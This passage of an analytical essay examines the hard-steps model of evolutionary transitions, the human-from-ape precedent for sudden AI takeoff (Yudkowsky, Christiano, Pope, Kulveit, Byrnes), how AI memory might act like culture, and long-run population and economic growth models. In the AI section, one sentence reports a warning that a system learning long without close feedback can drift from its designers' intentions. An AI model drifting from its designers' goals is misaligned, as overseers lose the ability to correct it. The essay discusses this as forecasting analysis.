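Other molecular clocks give different dates. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life* puts the first oxygen producers between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago, and *Adaptation of Fe-S Cluster Assembly to Rising O2 Levels over Geological Time* puts them at about 2.73 billion. *Timing the evolution of antioxidant enzymes in cyanobacteria* dates the start of the cyanobacterial lineage to 3.3 to 3.6 billion years ago, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 4.2 billion. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) report that estimates of the delay between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and its effect on the atmosphere range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions.

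Evidence from enzymes that use oxygen doesn't settle the matter. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, found that the enzymes microbes use to breathe oxygen arose only after oxygen built up in the air. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* cites studies that date most families of oxygen-using proteins to well before that.

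A long delay is plausible because volcanic gases and dissolved iron consume oxygen. If microbes release 90 units of oxygen a year and these sinks can absorb 100, none builds up, however long the microbes keep producing it. If production then rises to 105, or the sinks shrink to 85, oxygen starts to accumulate, so a modest change in either can greatly alter the atmosphere. Mills and colleagues mention changes in volcanoes and in the Earth's crust as possible causes. Fournier and colleagues add a biological one, since the groups of cyanobacteria that are now most abundant spread only around the time of the Great Oxidation.

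Geologists have found something like a burst followed by a plateau in atmospheric oxygen, though their measurements are rough. Oxygen rose from less than 0.001 per cent of its present level to perhaps 1 to 10 per cent, and settled near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Some estimates for the long period in between are as low as 0.05 per cent. These figures measure oxygen in the air, which levels off wherever production and consumption balance, so a plateau doesn't show that photosynthesis had stopped improving.

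### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had evolved fairly late in the period when the Sun keeps the Earth habitable. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would probably do so late. Carter judged the second explanation more likely.

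His model assumes that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once one step has happened, the next has a small, constant chance of happening each year. A step is hard if its average wait is much longer than the habitable window T. The chance that all n hard steps happen in time is about

Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the average waits. With a window of 5.4 billion years and five steps that each take 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 260 million succeeds.

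On the planets that succeed, the steps' difficulty has almost no effect on their dates. A step with an average wait of 100 billion years is about as likely to happen in the first billion years of the window as in the fourth, and the same is true of a step with an average wait of 10,000 billion. The n dates therefore behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. They cut the line into n + 1 pieces, all with the same average length:

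expected spacing = T ÷ (n + 1)

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical successful attempt, the three hardest locks take about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Someone who sees only the successful attempts can't tell the one-hour lock from the hundred-hour lock from these times.

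*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers have used the same mathematics to describe cancer since the 1950s. A cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the ages at which people develop cancer follow the predicted pattern. With cancer, researchers can also observe the people who never develop it.

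For the Earth, Hanson and colleagues use a window of about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. With n = 5, the expected spacing is 5.4 ÷ 6, or 0.9 billion years. The table compares this prediction with approximate dates for the five candidates Mills and colleagues found most popular.

| Step | Predicted date (billion years ago) | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.4 | 3.9 |
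| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Complex cells | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Animals | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.2 in the future | 0.0003 |

The match looks good, but the model predicts equal gaps only on average. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, warns that the dates should scatter by at least about as much as the gap between them. Six random pieces of a 5.4-billion-year line would typically include one of about 0.15 billion years and one of about 2.2 billion. The pieces in the Earth's record run only from 0.4 to 1.2 billion, and random points would leave all six at least 0.4 billion years long only about 5 per cent of the time. (If life began 200 million years earlier, the shortest piece would be 0.2 billion, and the corresponding figure would be 28 per cent.)

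The real record is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. The choice of events may explain this, because some authors use even spacing to decide which events qualify. Other lists fit the model worse. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) tried seven steps and found the first three much too close together.

The number of steps is uncertain too. If the 1.1 billion years remaining are a typical gap, the formula gives about four steps, but if the 0.4 billion years before life appeared are typical, it gives about twelve. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future for life implies fewer hard steps. If 1.9 billion years remain, the formula gives about two.

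The shrinking gaps in the lists of milestones therefore don't require a law of acceleration over the first four billion years. A handful of hard steps at roughly even intervals can account for that part of the record. But if *Homo sapiens* was the last of five hard steps, the chance that another of the five fell within the previous six million years is about one in 180. Language, farming and industry came too close together for each to be a hard step, so their rapid pace needs a different explanation.

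### What observers can't see

The model depends on an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories produce observers. Every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens on most planets or on one in a trillion. For the same reason, *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cautions against treating life's early start as a sign that life begins easily. If the later steps usually take a very long time, only planets where life began early will have observers.

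In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned the argument into a statistical estimate. They assumed almost nothing about how long each step takes, allowing average waits from about the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then asked which waits fit the Earth's record, counting only worlds where every step succeeded. The record ruled out very short waits but not very long ones. In a model with life, complex cells and intelligence as the three steps, more than 99 per cent of the probability fell on rates so low that a planet like the Earth has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence.

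Much of that result comes from the starting assumptions, which already gave such rates a 73 per cent probability. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats humans' late arrival as only weak evidence that intelligence is improbable. Some philosophers argue that a person should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. That rule would lead people to believe that intelligence is common, but it would also make them almost certain that the universe is infinite, whatever astronomers find.

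Repeated evolution is better evidence, because observers could exist even if a step had happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom note that people and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses and crows evolved memory and tool use independently of our ancestors. This suggests that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not very hard, but it leaves open how hard it was to get from there to people.

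### Luck or a changing planet

Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* in 2025 that there may be no hard steps. An event that seems to have happened only once may not have been unlikely. The first organisms to make a change may have occupied the available niche and kept others out, or other lineages may have made the same change and died out without trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from captured bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about this second capture.

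On this view, the timing depended on the environment. For the first half of the Earth's history, the air probably held too little oxygen for complex cells. People need more than half of today's level, and the air has reliably held that much only for the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. People may therefore have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, which they don't claim to have disproved.

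*Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson's reply, grants that any single transition may have waited for oxygen, but objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between transitions are similar in length to one another and to the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The objection has limited force, because the hard-steps model itself predicts a lot of scatter in the gaps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for land vertebrates. This made faster rates more likely, but they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence is less than one in a trillion. That figure again depends on how long the starting assumptions allow the waits to be.

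Both explanations may be partly right. Hanson and colleagues subtract fixed delays from the window. If the delay before oxygen rose took up 2 billion years of the Earth's 5.4-billion-year window, 3.4 billion remain for hard steps, and a typical gap of 1.1 billion implies about two of them. Carter adds that living things partly caused the rise of oxygen, so the delay may have been due to an unlikely biological step. Telescope observations could help distinguish the two explanations. Oxygen-rich air should be common on old, Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step.

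### What carries over to AI

Waiting times in evolution are a poor guide to how long researchers will need. Suppose a useful change requires 20 particular yes-or-no features, and none helps without the rest. Blind variation then needs about a million tries on average, while a researcher who can test each feature separately needs 20. But a researcher who can't measure partial progress faces nearly the same search as evolution did, so a billion-year wait doesn't show whether a problem is easy or hard for people. Engineers also don't have to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that replaying a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law could provide, but AI developers have made progress by other methods.

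The delay between invention and effect is a more useful comparison, because it doesn't depend on blind search. Cyanobacteria had to spread and produce oxygen faster than the sinks removed it before they could change the air. A similar delay could separate Davidson's capabilities takeoff from his impact takeoff if firms lack the data, equipment or permission to use capable systems. The length of the oxygen delay can't be used to estimate the delay for AI, since volcanoes and the chemistry of rocks helped to set it. But if Fournier and colleagues are right, someone who monitored only the air would have noticed almost nothing for hundreds of millions of years after microbes evolved the ability to split water, and might then have mistaken the Great Oxidation for the moment of invention. A forecaster who relied on economic statistics could likewise date the arrival of capable AI too late.

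## Language and human evolution as a precedent for AI

The most commonly cited precedent for a sudden AI takeoff is the evolution of humans from apes. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. If a modest change to a brain had such large effects, a modest improvement to an AI system might too.

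### The chimpanzee argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this argument for many years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he credits most of the difference to better mental algorithms rather than brain size. He reasons that if quadrupling the ape-sized brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to make a human, the evolutionary path from one to the other would have been much shorter. He adds that no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output. He therefore expects the largest gains from better-designed minds, smaller gains from bigger or faster ones, and the smallest from adding more minds. He concedes that there is little solid data on how intelligence grows with the number of neurons.

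Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection favoured skills such as chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and changed fairly few genes, yet the resulting brains could also handle metallurgy and nuclear engineering. He concluded that small design changes that open up many fields at once must exist, and that AI developers might come across one. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of our effect on the environment.

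Nobody has measured that 95 per cent. The gap also looks sharper than it was because the species in between are extinct. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about two thirds the size of ours, made hand axes, probably used fire and spread from Africa to Indonesia. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. If both were still alive, we would see a graded series from apes to humans.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that our ancestors' brains improved gradually, but argue that the effects were sudden, as in nuclear fission. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one further neutron on average, and runs away if each releases more than one.

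Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron releases. When k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each neutron in a chain reaction produces an average of k new ones, a single neutron with k = 0.99 leads to a total of 100 neutrons before the reaction stops. Raising k by 2 per cent, to 1.01, makes the number in each round keep rising, and the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000.

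The threshold determines whether growth continues, but not how fast. At k = 1.01, the number of neutrons takes 70 rounds to double. A round of fission lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so the number doubles almost at once. If a round instead lasted 25 years, about one human generation, the number would double every 1,700 years at the same k. The human case could therefore be good evidence that intelligence has a threshold without showing how quickly AI would improve after crossing one.

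Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what the human threshold was, but they suggest communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough. AI might be missing only one ingredient, such as long-term memory, and improve abruptly once developers supply it. They also suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that AI may need an entirely new design.

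Their figures offer a partial test of the suggestion about size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or roughly five successive fourfold increases. The models became far more useful, but none of those increases set off a runaway. This is evidence against a fourfold increase being enough to trigger one, though the threshold may lie at a larger size or depend on something other than size.

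### When language began

Language is a popular candidate for the human threshold. Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, think most of its components came together in one sudden event. Others, including Steven Pinker, think it developed through many small improvements, each useful on its own. Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers have to date it indirectly.

*Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Miyagawa et al., 2025) uses the dates at which human populations separated to estimate when people had the capacity for language. Every living population has full language, so the capacity was probably there before the earliest split, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. Across 15 genetic studies, the median date for the split was 136,000 years ago from whole genomes, 138,000 from the Y chromosome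 and 110,000 from DNA that passes only through mothers. The paper puts the split at 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. This method gives a latest date for the capacity but no earliest one, and Miyagawa told MIT News that people must have had it "by then, or before".

The date of this split is uncertain. A paper in *Science* put it between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago, but the blog post *Khoisan may not have diverged ~300,000 years ago* questions that estimate. If the older estimate is right, the capacity for language is about as old as our species. The reasoning also assumes that the two populations didn't mix much after they separated. If they did mix, genes that helped with language could have arisen later in one group and spread to the other.

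Behaviour that seems to need language became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, according to Miyagawa and colleagues, though ornaments, burials and engravings appear sporadically earlier among Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. Their examples include pierced shells, patterned ostrich eggshells and pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, engraved about 77,000 years ago. They propose that language triggered the change. Many archaeologists think instead that modern behaviour developed piece by piece, and the team accepts that its evidence can't decide between a sudden and a gradual origin of language. Even on their account, the behaviour became routine some 35,000 years, or about 1,400 generations, after the latest date for the language capacity.

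Farming came much later still, about 12,000 years ago and some 123,000 years after Miyagawa's date. If people's stock of useful knowledge grew a thousandfold in that interval, which is a generous guess, it doubled ten times, or about once every 12,000 years. A reader commenting on Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* concludes that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other human species, and that the sharp turn came with farming.

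The same reader points out that farming began independently in six places. Six lucky inventions within a few thousand years would be a strange coincidence after so long without farming, so a shared cause is more likely, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age. Either way, a brain capable of language wasn't enough by itself to bring rapid change.

### Culture as a second inheritance

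Many anthropologists attribute human success to culture rather than to cleverer individuals. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. Henrich argues that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture directly, rather than producing it as a by-product of intelligence. He told the magazine that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. In Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that complex tools, mathematics and social institutions appeared too soon after our split from chimpanzees for selection on physical traits alone to explain them.

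Faithful copying is central to Henrich's account. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape 75000 Years Ago?* quotes a passage on how human infants became very good at copying without understanding. A procedure for making a tool can then become increasingly complex, because children reproduce all its steps, including those whose purpose nobody could explain.

Small gains in copying can matter a great deal. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland on chains of learners, where each person copies a skill from the one before. If each copy succeeds with probability f, the skill lasts on average for

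1 ÷ (1 − f)

people, counting the inventor. At 90 per cent that is 10 people, at 95 per cent 20, and at 99 per cent 100.

Better copying alone still leads to a plateau. If each generation invents ten techniques and keeps 95 per cent of the old ones, the total levels off at 200, where losses equal inventions. For growth to continue, old techniques have to help people invent new ones. Suppose every 100 existing techniques lead to four new ones per generation. At 95 per cent fidelity, the stock is multiplied by 0.95 + 0.04, or 0.99, each generation and shrinks unless something else adds to it. At 97 per cent, it is multiplied by 1.01 and keeps growing, by the same calculation as for fission. Another commenter under Kulveit's post also puts the threshold at the point where people pass on enough new knowledge to make up for what is lost when they die.

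On this account, a small improvement in copying could have started the growth without any jump in individual intelligence. The LessWrong writer berglund (2020) argues in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* that the human precedent applies to AI only if AI also switches to a new way of improving, such as recursive self-improvement or fast coordination between many AI systems.

Culture also explains part of the contrast between apes and astronauts. The Moon landing drew on the work of about 400,000 people and on centuries of written science, so it shows what a civilisation can do rather than what a single brain can do. But individual brains matter too, since chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes or taught to sign learned some signs but never a full language.

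It is also unclear why cumulative culture is so rare if it is so useful. The usual answer is that other animals lack prerequisites such as the ability to predict one another's behaviour. Stout and Hecht (2017) object that this leaves the rarity of those prerequisites unexplained, since they should be useful too. They describe an alternative from Pinker, in which our ancestors happened to have a combination of traits that made large brains worthwhile despite their drawbacks.

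### Christiano: selection for something else

Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by arguing that chimpanzees evolved to survive as chimpanzees, not to do science or accumulate knowledge. Groups that pool what they know can dominate other species, but an individual gains little by teaching, and selection acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If general ability helps, they will build a poor version of it as early as they can and then improve it, so usefulness should rise more steadily than it did in our ancestors.

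A steady takeoff could still be fast. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and even a four-year doubling would be far faster than anything in economic history.

Yudkowsky answers that the reason evolution took so long doesn't change what it produced. Humans prove that a small change can produce a wide range of abilities, whether or not anyone was aiming for them. He thinks it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a person. But developers could then give it a hundred times the computing power, and nothing guarantees years of moderate economic change before it becomes far more capable.

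Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives a probability of roughly 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30 per cent to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. The argument requires both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15 per cent.

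Ngo's figure for developers is low partly because AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If an overlooked idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late, when computing is cheaper, can produce a bigger jump than discovering it early. Developers may also train for what they can measure and hope that other abilities follow, much as they did in human evolution.

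Evidence since that debate favours Christiano more on one point. In 2021, Yudkowsky judged that GPT-3 was less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Later models became useful for a growing range of work, and there was no long period when slightly weaker models were nearly worthless. So AI hasn't yet repeated the step from ape to human, although this doesn't rule out a sudden step later.

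### Pope: the learning that death erased

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its offspring inherit only genes. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

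In Pope's view, human capabilities rose sharply because culture preserved learning that evolution had been discarding. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of short-lived ones. They therefore can't make a similar gain by recovering lost learning. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, or if they gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human takeoff.

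Culture can't have advanced 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution for most of human history. People spent more than nine tenths of the time since Miyagawa's date for language, about 123,000 years, as foragers with stone tools. At that rate, culture would have advanced as much in those years as genetic evolution does in about 12 billion. Something besides the loss of learning at death must have held people back.

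### How well does anyone understand culture?

Kulveit doubts that death was ever such a complete barrier. Animals pass on much more than genes. They teach and imitate, hand down useful microbes, and leave behind structures such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and Kulveit thinks they could transmit a great deal of learned behaviour between generations. If so, this capacity did not lead to a takeoff in monkeys.

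A defender of Pope could answer that such a channel gives every generation the same fixed benefit, whereas human culture lets knowledge accumulate. But that doesn't explain why accumulation began in only one lineage. Kulveit suggests that culture started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and competed as genes do, and that this led to fire, symbols and trade. The trigger could have been tiny. He imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits makes an ape 50 per cent fitter. Apes could have had ample capacity to pass the string on for millions of years before one of them found it, and the change would still have been sudden.

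Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause of the human takeoff from people alive today. Modern children absorb far more than young chimpanzees do, but people have spent about ten thousand generations adapting to culture, so this ability may be a result of the takeoff rather than its cause. He concludes that nobody understands the human case well enough to use it to predict a jump in AI or to rule one out.

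Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks Pope covers only part of what progress requires. People have to generate ideas and pass them on, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense.

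In January 2025, Byrnes thought that public AI models couldn't yet do all this to any significant degree, noting that AI hadn't independently proved a long-standing conjecture. AI systems have since proved several, but his question about accumulation remains useful because a model can find a good idea without retaining it.

### What counts as a lifetime in AI?

Whether AI has the gap Pope describes depends on what you compare to an animal's lifetime. Training sets a model's weights, the parameters that store what it has learned. The model then uses those weights in many separate sessions, and what it works out in one session normally doesn't change them.

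| In human evolution | If training is the lifetime | If one session is the lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Network design and training method | Weights |
| Lifetime learning | Weights | What the model works out during the session |
| Culture | Data passed from one model to the next | Saved notes, shared memory, retraining on past sessions |
| Lost at death | Little, since developers keep the weights | Whatever nobody saves |

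Pope's argument fits the middle column, where developers keep nearly everything. Kulveit's objection fits the last one. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model retained it. In his comparison, AI systems lose most of what they learn during deployment, and better memory could do for them what culture did for people. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* also warns that a system that learns for a long time without close feedback can drift from what its designers intended.

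Copying could make the effect much stronger than it was in humans. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each spend a day on a different problem. If the developer combines their lessons overnight, every copy starts the next morning with a thousand days of extra experience. People can't copy what they have learned into each other, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

Copying also has drawbacks. Copies with the same weights share the same blind spots, and many may make the same discovery, whereas human culture draws on people who differ. A shared memory spreads mistakes as well as discoveries, so it helps only if the system is good at selecting what to keep, as Byrnes stresses. AI has also already received the largest benefit it could get from culture, because developers train models on centuries of human writing. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language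 and science may not be thresholds for AI.

Shared memory can also develop gradually. A developer can start by giving a model a file of notes, then retrain it every few months, and later every night. If each round of learning at first multiplies the system's useful knowledge by 0.99 and later by 1.01, nobody may notice when the multiplier passes 1. But a round that took our ancestors 25 years might take an AI system a day. If each daily round multiplied knowledge by 1.01, knowledge would double about every 70 days and grow about 38-fold in a year. Where learning depends on slow physical experiments, each round, and therefore each doubling, would take longer.

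## Long-run population and economic output

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. Growth had sped up so regularly that a hyperbola fitted the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

If N is the number of people and t the calendar year, the fitted curve is

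N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The term in brackets is the number of years left until doomsday. Its exponent is almost exactly 1, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, 67 years were left, so the population was due to double in about 34 years and again about 17 years later.

The table compares the formula's values with better estimates, which come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) up to 1990 and from the United Nations after that.

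| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades after the paper came out, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the forecast began to fail only around 1993. But the growth rate fell below the formula's during the 1970s, almost twenty years before the total population did. The formula required growth to rise from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate was about 2 per cent in the 1960s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s.

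Only the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Crowded animals compete for food, which is why their numbers often follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues let the human growth rate rise with population because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural limits. In the power law dA/dt = kA^r, their fit gave r ≈ 2.

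They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date of doomsday from the evidence of their time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Doomsday didn't happen, even though the forecasts would have converged on its date for over a thousand years, so convergence alone doesn't make a forecast trustworthy.

### Why population growth slowed

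The paper ended by suggesting a "peoplo-stat", some way to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls from their conversations that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before shortages forced them to. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

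Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Parents go on having large families, so the population grows faster. Then birth rates fall too. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births, schooling makes each child more expensive, and women with good jobs give up more income when they stay at home. *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (Turner, 2025) describes the pattern as consistent across prosperous societies with well-educated women. *Experts* (Nater, 2026) reports that about two thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population steady.

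Limits on how fast people can reproduce would eventually have ended the trend even if nobody had wanted smaller families. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by 2016 the population would have had to double every five years to stay on the trend. Even if every couple had eight surviving children and a generation lasted 25 years, the population would double only every 12.5 years.

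### Kremer's loop

The economist Michael Kremer showed how a growing population could make itself grow faster. His model begins with the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

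growth rate of technology = g × population

where g measures how inventive each person is.

Better technology raises output, but the amount of land is fixed, so output per person falls as more people share the land. Kremer adds the assumption, taken from Thomas Malthus, that population rises when income is above some subsistence level and falls when it is below. Extra output therefore turns into extra people rather than higher incomes. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people, and

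growth rate of population = 3g × population

This is hyperbolic growth. Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.01 per cent a year. Their numbers grow by 0.03 per cent a year and double in about 2,300 years. A billion people would improve it ten times as fast, and their numbers would double in about 230 years.

The equation still reaches infinity at a finite date if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Growth is slower in this case, with the growth rate rising with roughly the two-thirds power of population.

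Kremer finds that population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. But many things besides population have increased over history, and any of them might explain the acceleration. A better test would compare several regions of different sizes that had no contact with each other.

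Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, came close to providing one. They cut land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. Kremer got the predictions in the table by setting the model's one free parameter to match the Old World.

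| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | none given |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked some Australian tools, such as the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

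That is good evidence for such a distant period, but five regions are too few to rule out other causes. A larger landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate. The model's prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. In *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) gives a counterexample from within the Old World. He infers from genetic diversity that sub-Saharan Africa had more people than Eurasia for most of human history, yet it began farming later. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* argues that the model should include population density as well as total population.

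The trend broke at the step in the loop where output raises population. People still produce ideas, and ideas still raise output, but since the demographic transition extra output has made people richer without making them more numerous. Kremer's fuller model allows for this. If population can't grow fast enough to absorb all the new output, incomes rise slowly, and once they are high enough, birth rates fall.

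### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long record looks more like a few periods of steady exponential growth than one accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides estimates of world output over two million years into foraging, farming and industrial modes. It treats the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size isn't a kind of economic output.

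| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one did. He divides the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, by each of the three past speed-ups and gets doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about a thousandfold in 20 weeks.

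The starting figure of 6.3 years is shorter than any doubling time the world economy has had, because Hanson's equation blends old and new growth modes and treats industry as still taking over from farming, with the halfway point in 2020. At that point, the blended economy should double about every 12 or 13 years, but according to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. If industry's true doubling time is 19 years, Hanson's method gives a next doubling time of between 4 and 21 weeks.

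Combining the modes differently changes the forecast much more. Hanson also tried adding exponentials together. This needed four economic modes, because the shift to industry split into one mode that doubled every 58 years and another that doubled every 15. With smaller jumps between modes, the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson prefers the blended version, but the simple sum did better when he fitted both to data ending in 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the simple sum and 22-fold from the blended version.

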